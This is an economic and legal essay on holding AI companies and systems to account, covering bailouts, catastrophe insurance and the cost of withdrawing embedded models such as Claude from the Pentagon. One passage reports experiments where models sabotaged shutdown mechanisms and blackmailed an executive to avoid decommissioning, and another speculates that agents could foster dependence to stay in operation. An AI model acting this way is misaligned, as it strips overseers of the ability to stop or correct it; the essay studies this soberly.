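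Managers who must show that they took reasonable steps will keep records of every step. Much of this can be defensive, such as copying colleagues on a warning that nobody intends to act on. But a written warning also makes it harder for those colleagues to claim later that they did not know. The most useful paperwork is probably the statement of responsibilities, because writing it requires a company to decide who is in charge before anything goes wrong. The government plans to remove the detailed requirements for these statements from legislation and let regulators set their own, so the statements' value will depend on which requirements the regulators keep.

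Liability could plausibly drive away good managers, but there is little evidence that it does. The concern is probably strongest for heads of compliance and risk, who can be responsible for stopping misconduct without sharing much in the profits from it. Chief executives earn enough to accept more risk. Fines that are small compared with their pay won't deter many of them from taking the job or from being careless. Bans and lost bonuses are stronger threats, as Staley's case shows. British rules prevent firms from paying regulators' fines for their employees.

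### Nvidia and the replaceable manager

All of these penalties assume that someone else can do the manager's job. In November 2026 that assumption was tested at Nvidia, whose chips most leading AI companies use. Jensen Huang, who had led the company since he co-founded it in 1993, resigned as chief executive after news reports, some about his private life, alleged that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The Trump administration said it had no evidence that he had acted unlawfully.

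The shares fell, and President Trump pressed for Huang's return. On November 23, less than two weeks after Huang resigned, the board reinstated him (Stanciuc, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, 2026). The board had not previously intended to bring him back, according to Holt's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and president, effective immediately* (2026).

Nvidia announced that the vote was unanimous and that the directors were satisfied with Huang's candor. They had received "input from senior levels of the United States government", which made them confident that he posed no national security risk. A committee of independent directors would still finish investigating the alleged foreign effort, with Huang's cooperation. Nvidia also said it would keep cooperating with government investigations and hire a chief compliance officer, who would report to a board committee.

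No enforcer had punished Huang, and the allegations may involve no wrongdoing on his part. In that case, bringing him back was reasonable. His absence was too short to show whether Nvidia could manage without him. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, ran the company while continuing in her usual job. The fall in the shares is hard to interpret, because investors may have feared the allegations as much as the loss of Huang, and AI shares had been falling since October. Shareholders' losses are also not the same as harm to the public.

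However, the board reinstated its chief executive before its own investigation was over. If the committee finds a serious problem, the directors will have to remove a man they have just called the right person to lead the company, knowing how investors and the president reacted last time. Government investigators are also in an awkward position, since senior officials have already reassured the board about him.

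Barclays could replace Staley in a day because he was a salaried manager, the bank had procedures for replacing him, and rival banks employed many people who could do similar work. A founder whom investors and governments associate with a company's success is harder to replace, even if the company would do just as well under someone else. Directors can reduce this dependence by preparing a successor and gradually giving that person real authority. But this takes years, and a chief executive who wants to stay has little reason to help.

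## Whether AI companies are becoming too costly to let fail

By late 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, although its sales were running at about $20 billion a year. On November 5 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told The Wall Street Journal that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let companies finance the chips for their data centers. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered, "Exactly." Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quoted the exchange in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

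Friar soon retreated, saying the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout of AI. He said the country had several leading AI companies and that others would replace any that failed. Other officials also ruled out a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

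OpenAI had already asked in writing for other kinds of help. Nine days before Friar's interview, it asked the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers. It also suggested grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of the grid equipment that data centers need. In an earlier letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) posted, Warren suspected OpenAI of deliberately entangling itself with the economy so that the government would have to step in. The requests don't prove this. Unlike an implicit guarantee, a loan guarantee has a stated limit and the government can charge the company for it.

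Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI gains more from the impression that the government would bail it out than from an actual bailout. Investors who fear a bubble are more willing to put in money if they think the government would rescue the company. Central bankers stay vague about rescues to make creditors careful. In this case the vagueness helped OpenAI, until Friar's remark forced officials to end it.

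### How a failure could spread

The largest technology companies used to pay for data centers mainly out of their profits. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* quotes a Morgan Stanley estimate of $2.9 trillion for 2025 to 2028. About $800 billion of that would be private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and similar lenders instead of banks.

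According to Warren, OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for OpenAI, which had comparatively little debt of its own. If OpenAI stopped paying for computing power, partners such as Oracle and CoreWeave would still owe the money.

Some suppliers have also invested in their customers. In September 2025 Nvidia promised to invest $100 billion in OpenAI over time, while OpenAI agreed to buy large amounts of Nvidia's equipment. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and owns $10 billion of shares. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both the shares and the customer.

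Shareholders could lose far more than lenders. The eight most valuable American technology companies were worth $22 trillion in March 2026, or 36 percent of the S&P 500 index, according to the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. The top eight made up 15 percent at the peak of the dot-com bubble. If shareholders lost half of the $22 trillion and spent 3 cents less for every dollar lost, spending would fall by $330 billion, or about 1 percent of American output. Some of these shareholders live abroad, so spending in the United States would fall by less.

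This is a good reason to fight a recession but a weaker one to rescue a company. The rescues of AIG, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac protected creditors but took most of the shareholders' wealth, so rescuing an AI company on the same terms would not give households their savings back.

A few weeks after ruling out a bailout, Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal "would risk recession". The two statements are compatible if the government would let one AI company fail but not the whole industry. This problem, known as "too many to fail", gives each company a reason to make the same bets as its competitors.

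Friar also appealed to rivalry with China. Governments have rescued companies for similar reasons before. Leicht cites Lockheed, which the American government saved in 1971 because it needed the company's military production. The Open Markets Institute replies that AI is not strategically important. That is hard to accept now that, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes, an AI model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system. But a country can need the technology without needing to protect a particular developer's lenders.

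### Why an AI company is not a bank

Continental Illinois lost 30 percent of its funding in ten days because its creditors could withdraw their money. AI companies have no depositors, and their shareholders can refuse to invest more but cannot withdraw what the company has already spent. Officials would therefore probably have months to prepare for an AI company's failure, rather than a weekend. They could still have less time than they expected, because a company that loses money and constantly needs to raise more can run short of cash soon after investors change their minds.

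An AI company can also keep operating in bankruptcy. American airlines have kept flying for years while courts reduced their debts, and a data center can keep running under new owners. Leicht adds that many of the industry's commitments are for buildings not yet started and chips not yet shipped. Canceling those orders would hurt suppliers but destroy little that already exists.

Bankruptcy protects equipment better than it protects lenders. Suppose a fund has lent $60 million against a data center that cost $100 million. If one operator fails, a competitor might buy the data center for $70 million, and the fund loses nothing. If ten operators fail together, the most likely buyers are short of cash too. The price might drop to $30 million, and the fund would lose half its money even though every machine still worked. Acharya and Yorulmazer described the same fall in price when many banks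 fail at once. Chips also lose value as better ones appear, so a lender cannot safely wait years for prices to recover.

Sacks's argument about substitutes has a similar limit. Competitors could probably take over OpenAI's customers if OpenAI alone had mismanaged its finances. But Leicht doubts the rest of the industry would survive OpenAI's failure, because so many companies have deals with it and investors treat it as a stand-in for AI as a whole.

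Governments may therefore be most likely to rescue the lenders. Banks, insurers and pension funds have helped finance data centers, and some of them hold money that customers can withdraw or depend on for retirement. A government could let an AI company go bankrupt and still end up protecting its lenders.

### The market falls in autumn 2026

The AI sector lost $500 billion in value in the first six days of the turmoil over Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, according to Senator Adam Schiff's *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026). That is about 2 percent of what the eight largest technology companies had been worth in March.

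On November 26 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making trouble in one area more likely to spread to others. The Bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total. That is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

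The Bank also found that disturbances in one market had so far had limited effects on others, and that the British financial system had been resilient. This is mildly reassuring, but shareholders bear most of the losses when share prices fall. A series of defaults on loans to data-center companies would be a harder test for the financial system. Smaller operators often depend on a few customers, whereas the cloud giants can repay their bonds with income from other businesses.

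Meanwhile, American politicians were discussing whether the government should own part of the AI industry. In June, *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that both President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were interested. In July, Altman suggested that leading AI companies each give the government 5 percent of their shares, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

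A government stake in an AI company could repay the public for risks it already bears, but it could also make the government more lenient in a crisis. OpenAI was worth about $840 billion in early 2026, so a 5 percent stake would have been worth about $42 billion. A government holding those shares would have a reason to prefer a rescue that spared shareholders, as TARP did, to one that took nearly everything from them, as the rescue of AIG did. Investors might also take the stake as a sign that the government would not let the company fail.

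### What a promise of no bailout is worth

In October 2026 two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, proposed a resolution against federal rescues of AI companies and of financial institutions that fail because they invested in AI. The nonbinding resolution called for failing businesses to go through bankruptcy (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*).

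Schiff made a similar promise in November. He compared the industry's opaque debts to the mortgage market before 2008 and suggested investors might be counting on another bailout. "We won't bail them out," he wrote. He planned to introduce a resolution against AI bailouts when Congress returned, and he would be the first senator to do so, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026).

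A promise not to rescue AI companies is time inconsistent. It is easy to make while the companies are solvent, and a later Congress can ignore it. In 2008 the House voted against a rescue fund and reversed that vote four days later.

But a promise not to rescue companies can still matter if breaking it is embarrassing. In the earlier example, deterrence was worth $18 billion. Suppose the bankruptcy of one AI company would cost bystanders $20 billion. Without a promise, the government rescues the company. If breaking a promise would cost the government the equivalent of another $5 billion, a rescue would cost $23 billion in total, so the government lets the company fail. If the collapse of the whole industry would cost bystanders $300 billion, the government rescues the industry with or without the promise.

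Since 2010, the law has allowed the Federal Reserve to use its emergency lending powers only for programs open to many borrowers, so it could not rescue a single AI company with a loan, as it did AIG. A determined Congress could therefore make such a rescue difficult. In a general panic, however, the Federal Reserve could lend to a wide range of firms without waiting for Congress.

An AI bailout would probably be unpopular, which makes a promise to refuse one more believable. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue in *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* that Democrats could build a lasting majority by refusing a bailout. Leicht points out that AI companies employ few people compared with the carmakers the government rescued after 2008. But a president who pressed for Jensen Huang's return while Nvidia's shares were falling might act to stop a much larger fall.

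Schiff's more useful proposal was for regulators to reduce risk and debt before a crisis, including at regional banks and pension funds. Regulators could, for example, limit how much a bank or insurer can lend against chips and data centers. If lenders could survive the bankruptcy of their AI borrowers, a future government would have much less reason to step in.

### Do lenders already expect a rescue?

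Nobody appears to have measured whether AI companies borrow more cheaply because lenders expect the government to save them. Leicht plausibly claims that the impression of a guarantee helps OpenAI raise money, but he doesn't estimate by how much. Warren asked OpenAI how much federal loan guarantees would reduce its interest costs, but those guarantees would be explicit, not assumed by lenders.

The Bank of England reported in December 2025 that credit spreads were narrow by historical standards. That was true of corporate borrowing generally, and investors may simply have been optimistic.

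The methods economists use to estimate what banks gain from an expected rescue would work badly for much of the AI industry. Credit-rating agencies publish no long record of government support for AI companies, and privately held companies have no daily share price that economists could use to estimate their chance of failure. The large cloud companies have traded shares and bonds, but they are so unlikely to default that a guarantee would barely change their borrowing costs. If such a company had a 0.1 percent chance each year of failing without a rescue, and its lenders would then lose half their money, they would charge 5 basis points for that risk. A 50 percent chance of a rescue would save the company only 2.5 basis points.

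Smaller data-center companies are a better place to look for signs that lenders expect a rescue. If such a company has a 5 percent chance of trouble each year, lenders charge 250 basis points if they expect no rescue and 125 if they think one is as likely as not. Researchers could check whether these companies' spreads fell after Friar's interview and rose after Sacks's denial, compared with those of equally risky companies outside AI. Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, because investors also learned something about OpenAI's finances from both remarks.

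### Charity hazard

An AI company may also expect public money after an accident. Trout (2025) uses the term *charity hazard* for this problem in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* A company that expects the state to pay after a catastrophe buys too little insurance and takes too little care. Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, so he has a financial interest in the subject.

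Suppose an AI company has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $50 billion. Better safeguards would halve that chance and cost $150 million a year. They would prevent $250 million of harm a year on average, so they are worth having. But if the company expects the government to pay for everything above $20 billion, the safeguards save it only $100 million a year on average, and it has no financial reason to adopt them or to buy more than $20 billion of insurance.

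Unlike Shavell's judgment-proof offender, this company could afford to pay. Trout finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof, but a company with enough money to pay can still be careless if it expects someone else to pay.

Trout thinks charity hazard requires two conditions. The catastrophe must be large enough to prompt an emergency government response, and people must see the industry as so important to the economy or national security that the government will support it afterward. He considers the first condition met until experts can rule out dangers such as an AI system helping criminals make biological weapons or causing critical infrastructure to fail. He argues that the second is becoming more likely as politicians of both parties describe AI as vital.

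Instead of bailing the company out, the government might clean up the damage, compensate victims, or give the company cheap loans and contracts to speed its recovery. In each case the company avoids a cost it caused.

Trout is less sure how often this happens when someone is clearly to blame. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the responsible companies relied on the government's emergency services, but he found little evidence that taxpayers paid much of the bill. A disaster could also turn the public against the industry, as the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did in 1979. Companies that expect harsh new regulation after an accident have less reason to count on generous help from the government.

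### Charging for the guarantee

A government that will probably cover catastrophic losses from AI anyway could charge AI companies for that guarantee. The companies would buy private insurance for the first part of a loss and pay the government in advance to cover a further amount, up to a cap.

In the example, suppose private insurers cover the first $20 billion and the government covers the next $30 billion, and each charges the loss it expects. The company pays $200 million a year to insurers and $300 million to the government. Safeguards that halve the risk cost $150 million and reduce the total charge by $250 million, so the company installs them. If the government charged a flat $300 million whatever the risk, the safeguards would save only $100 million, and the company would again do without them.

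American nuclear power is the usual precedent, but it fits only partly. Private insurers would not fully cover early reactors, so the government agreed to cover losses above what operators could insure. It charged operators nearly flat fees for this coverage and later phased it out over concerns about charity hazard, the tendency to buy too little insurance when government relief is expected. Operators now buy private insurance for losses up to a set amount. If an accident costs more than that, all operators must contribute afterward, up to a cap.

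Trout thinks it matters when companies pay for insurance. In 1975 Congress required nuclear plant operators to share large losses, but they did not start seriously inspecting one another until after Three Mile Island. They also set up a mutual insurer then, owned by its customers, and began paying it in advance. Trout wants the government to require the major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a similar mutual. Each developer would then lose money if another caused a disaster, so it would have a reason to object when others behaved recklessly.

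Trout and colleagues expect the largest AI losses to need several kinds of protection, possibly including a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, government backstops and *catastrophe bonds*, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. They classify losses above about $50 billion as almost impossible to insure privately. They also warn that a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy trillions if insurers suddenly withdrew coverage. The loss of terrorism insurance after the September 11 attacks stalled construction in a similar way.

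Setting the price would be difficult. There are no records of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a 1 percent chance, and governments have struggled to price even the risk of floods, which are common. An imperfect price that falls when a company becomes safer would still be better than a flat one.

The cap brings back the original problem, because a government that had sold $30 billion of cover would face enormous pressure to pay more after a $200 billion catastrophe. Companies would know this, so they would still have an implicit guarantee for the largest losses unless the government also required them to hold more capital or take specific precautions.

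## Whether an AI system can still be withdrawn once institutions depend on it

If OpenAI went bankrupt, a new owner could keep ChatGPT running. A government could also take a dangerous model off the market while its maker stayed in business. A government might therefore be able to punish an AI company even if it cannot do without the company's product, or do without the product even if it cannot punish the company.

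Fines, prosecutions and bans on government contracts punish the provider. An enforcer can also act on the system itself by restricting what it does, having the company retrain it, or withdrawing it. Restricting or retraining a system usually hurts bystanders less than withdrawing it, because customers keep most of the service. In April 2025, for example, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, caused it to flatter users so much that OpenAI reversed the change within days. ChatGPT kept running on the previous version.

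Withdrawal is much harder when a system has become *embedded*, meaning that institutions depend on it for work they cannot quickly do another way.

### Punishing the system itself

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, considered whether a court could convict an AI system. They thought a conviction might make owners and developers more careful, since those owners and developers could lose a valuable product, and might express condemnation on behalf of victims. But they concluded that modest changes to the liability of people and companies would be better.

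A threat can deter an AI system only if the system anticipates the sanction and changes its behavior to avoid it. A spam filter does neither. More capable systems might do both, but it is unclear what would count as a sanction for them. A company may run a million copies of one model, and switching off one copy does not affect the others. Retraining changes how a system behaves, but the system might not act to avoid being retrained.

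*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reviews experiments in which models faced a shutdown. In one set of more than 100,000 trials, some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. In a simulated company, leading models threatened with decommissioning blackmailed the responsible executive in 79 to 96 percent of runs. The expected sanction led these models to resist shutdown rather than behave better. The scenarios were artificial, and the models often suspected a test. In a benchmark of realistic and harmless situations, avoiding shutdown was among the motives that least often led to misbehavior, at about 16 percent.

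Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, worry that a capable AI system with its own goals might attack first if people could switch it off whenever they liked. They propose letting such systems own property and make enforceable contracts, so that both sides have more to gain from trade than from conflict. Courts could then also punish a system by taking its property. But shutting the system down would hurt its trading partners too, so the proposal could create new entities that cannot credibly be punished.

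Withdrawing an AI system protects the public whether or not the system cares about being withdrawn, and the lost revenue gives developers a reason to be careful. A regulator therefore does not have to settle whether the system cares before withdrawing it, but does have to consider how withdrawal would affect everyone who uses it.

### What withdrawal costs

In a simple model, withdrawing an AI system costs its users roughly what they lose each day without it, multiplied by the days they need to replace it. A hypothetical hospital that loses $1 million a day and needs ten days to install another system would lose $10 million.

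Replacing an AI system takes longer when many institutions use it, because they all need the same engineers, computing capacity and safety approvals at once. Suppose specialists can move 20 institutions at a time, and each move takes 10 days. If 300 institutions have to switch, they move in 15 groups, and the last group is ready after 150 days, compared with 10 for the first.

| Institutions using the system | Average days without it | Total cost |
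|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | $0.2 billion |
| 200 | 55 | $11 billion |
| 300 | 80 | $24 billion |

Withdrawing the system costs 120 times as much when it has 15 times as many users. Deterrence was worth $18 billion in the earlier example, so a threat to withdraw this system would be credible if 200 institutions used it but not if 300 did.

The enforcer can reduce the cost by letting each institution keep the old system until its replacement is ready, but the public bears any harm the system does in the meantime. If that harm is $100,000 a day at each institution, a gradual withdrawal from 300 institutions costs $2.4 billion instead of $24 billion. Gradual withdrawal is better whenever the system does less harm in a day than its absence would. Immediate withdrawal would be far better if the system were helping someone attack the power grid.

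Real costs would be less regular. Officials could move hospitals to the front of the queue, which would save money and lives. But a clinic can postpone appointments for a day much more easily than for three months, so the daily loss may grow over time.

### A model withdrawn after three days

Two American cases from 2026 show how much the length of use can matter. On June 9, Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

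Three days later, according to Perez, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The government cited a way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. It then trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the bypass. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the directive.

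Few institutions can have built much around Fable 5 in three days, and most users could go back to what they had used the week before. The daily loss was therefore probably small for all but a few specialists. The government also needed only a short withdrawal to obtain a better safeguard, after which customers got the model back. The same directive would have been much harder to issue a year later if hospitals and banks had come to rely on the model by then.

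### Seven months at the Pentagon

By early 2026 the American military was using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, inside the Maven Smart System, an intelligence analysis platform built by the software company Palantir. Anthropic's contract terms barred its use for domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. People still dispute who was right, but the case shows what it takes to exclude a supplier whose system is already embedded.

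On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that he was labeling the company a supply-chain risk and barring military contractors from doing business with it (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). The contractor ban was "effective immediately", but Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its own services to another provider (Bloomberg Government, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026). The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of the designation on March 5, also with immediate effect, according to a statement quoted in Fortune (2026).

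The military went on using Claude in its war with Iran after the federal ban, according to a CBS News report cited in Ticong's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (2026). Sources quoted by the Washington Post, and relayed by Capital Brief, described Claude as a key part of the campaign because it was built into Maven, which was identifying and ranking targets in real time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was a priority not to deprive troops of important tools during major combat operations (Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026)).

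Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks, according to Scientific American. Replacing Claude in systems already in use was slower. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

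On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, said that about 90 percent of the move off Anthropic was complete and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*), more than a month after Hegseth's deadline (Qué!, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic*). A Korean account of the BBC's report attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

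Courts reached conflicting conclusions about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which it had made under two different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon could stop using Claude but could not turn a contract dispute into a wider campaign against Anthropic (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude's continued use in its systems was a security risk (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review. The second ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defense work (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Court Says Pentagon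 Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

Judge Lin had also accepted that the Pentagon could drop Claude, so the law does not explain why removal took seven months. A faster switch may have been possible, since the Pentagon had set itself a six-month timetable and was fighting a war. But the delay shows that the Pentagon would rather keep using a product it had called a security risk than lose it at once. It could punish Anthropic, but its threat to exclude the company was credible only with a long transition. It also needed Anthropic to keep providing the service in the meantime, and a less cooperative supplier could have made that very difficult.

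The loss may have been smaller than officials feared in March. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not hampered operations. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok, a model from xAI, much faster. Both men had reasons to present the switch as a success. Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute. That remark is more believable because it was less convenient for the Pentagon.

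Vincent also quotes an unnamed official who said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed the government's platform, where staff could not build agents or connect the AI to their email, limits that a better model would not have fixed. Much of an AI system's value comes from its connections to other software, and rebuilding these can take longer than installing a new model.

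### SpaceX and GPT-4o

The government had fewer alternatives when it considered punishing SpaceX. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Elon Musk, President Trump suggested canceling the government contracts of Musk's companies. In July, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and decided that most were too important to the Defense Department and NASA to cancel. SpaceX launches military satellites and carries astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk had briefly threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries the astronauts, so each side could hurt the other.

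SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of Grok, in February 2026. So when the Pentagon replaced Claude partly with Grok, it gave more work to a supplier that the government had already found too hard to drop.

A system can also be hard to withdraw when a replacement is ready. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-5 did better on most tests, so by the simple model above, withdrawing GPT-4o should have caused almost no loss. But many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner, and some compared losing it to losing a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. The company retired it from ChatGPT the following February, this time with two weeks' notice. By then, only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

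This was a commercial decision, not a penalty, but a regulator who ordered the same withdrawal would have heard the same complaints and found it hard to know how much weight to give them. Several lawsuits blame GPT-4o for users' delusions and suicides, so the people most upset by a system's withdrawal may include some of those it harms.

### What 1,400 incidents show about dependence

A few prominent cases cannot show how often dependence protects a harmful system. Perez took a broader approach, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms. Two AI models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents under rules he had fixed beforehand. He resolved their disagreements by a set procedure and decided the hardest cases himself. He also excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. The other 1,213 divide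 as follows:

| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Someone or something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was technically possible, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require it | 506 |
| A stop would have needed technology that nobody had built | 126 |

Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical cutoff inside the system. Companies' own decisions accounted for 76, government orders for 58, courts for 41, and platforms or cloud providers for 34.

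The 340 unused stops are the most interesting group here, but Perez does not sort them by reason. An operator who kept a harmful system running because customers depended on it would count the same as one who never noticed the harm. Dependence may also have contributed to some of the 506 legal gaps. For example, American courts used a program called COMPAS in bail and sentencing decisions for years despite evidence of errors and racial bias. Perez classifies this as a lack of authority to stop it, but the courts' reliance on the program may have mattered too.

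The study therefore neither confirms nor refutes the idea that dependence makes AI systems unpunishable. Researchers could test it by checking how often the operator or regulator in the 340 cases mentioned disruption to users. They would probably find few examples, because most of the database concerns deepfakes, misinformation and similar harms, not systems embedded in hospitals or banks.

The classifications are also uncertain. The two models agreed in only 60 percent of incidents on whether a stop was feasible. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, he changed the classification of five. The number of legal gaps depends heavily on his rule of counting harms from deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal problems. The pattern was reversed for *agentic* systems, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Of their 35 gaps,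 30 were technical.

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain binding requirements to stop a system or service, and only those of the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam apply to AI systems in operation. The European Commission can separately make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of the forty fully sets out how to coordinate a stop or when the system may return.

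Two American proposals took into account the collateral harm from a shutdown. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure. Developers would have estimated the disruption themselves, although they had the most reason to exaggerate it. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would instead let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. The company could ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

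### How far the comparison with banks holds

In several ways, an AI system should be easier to withdraw than a bank is to close. Software is easy to copy, so a competitor with enough computing capacity can serve new customers without hiring and training thousands of people. Withdrawal is also reversible, which gives regulators less reason to fear making a mistake. Fable 5 came back after 19 days, whereas a bank that has lost its depositors may never recover. And withdrawing one model does not normally lead customers to abandon the others.

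Rival models reduce the harm further. If the 300 institutions in the example divided evenly among three models, withdrawing one would affect only 100 of them and cost $3 billion instead of $24 billion. But like banks that expect to be rescued together, institutions may feel safer using the same model as everyone else, because no regulator would dare to withdraw it from all of them.

The rivals may also share suppliers. Two models that run in the same data centers are poor substitutes for each other if those data centers fail, and a third company may not have enough chips to take on everyone else's customers. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that essential institutions that rely on shared models or infrastructure may fail together.

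People can also lose the skills they would need to take over. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the introduction and in 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, a hospital that withdrew the AI would do worse than it had before adopting it, and the daily loss in the model would grow the longer the hospital had used the system.

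*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this argument to whole societies. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI systems gradually take over the work, institutions have less reason to respond to human interests, even if no system tries to seize power. Officials decided Credit Suisse's fate in a single weekend, but society might never face a comparable moment of decision about AI, because each step toward dependence would look sensible on its own.

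This outcome is not inevitable. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegating work to AI is different from losing control of it, as long as people can still make the important decisions and replace the system. They make a conceptual argument and don't estimate how likely such a loss is. The same is largely true of Kulveit and colleagues.

A capable AI system might also try to make institutions depend on it so that it stays in operation. A coding agent could write programs that only it can maintain, or advise a company to dismiss the staff who know the old procedures. This is speculative, and only two of Perez's 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped, one of them a robotaxi that drove away from a police officer. Ordinary business incentives are a more immediate concern. A provider earns more when customers find it hard to leave, and it has less reason to make its product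 safe if it expects regulators to tolerate the product.

### Making withdrawal affordable

Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, such as sorting emergency patients, authorizing payments or supplying water. He found no such duty in existing continuity rules or AI laws. He also wants institutions to keep offline copies of essential records, and regulators to plan for working without the systems they may order stopped. Without such a plan, a regulator might need a model to investigate that same model's failures.

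Suppose each of the 300 institutions could do 70 percent of the work by other means. Each would lose $300,000 a day instead of $1 million, and withdrawal would cost $7.2 billion instead of $24 billion. That is well below $18 billion, so the threat would be credible again.

A fallback works only if staff practice it. In the example, switching the system off at every institution for four days a year would cost $360 million a year. These drills would save $16.8 billion in a real withdrawal, so the savings alone would justify them if the yearly chance of a withdrawal were above about 2 percent. The drills would also reveal problems that written plans, such as banks' living wills, can miss. Perez lists at least six places where someone can interrupt an AI agent, including the model, its connections to other software and the servers, and different companies often control them. Stopping the model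 does not cancel payments the agent has already ordered.

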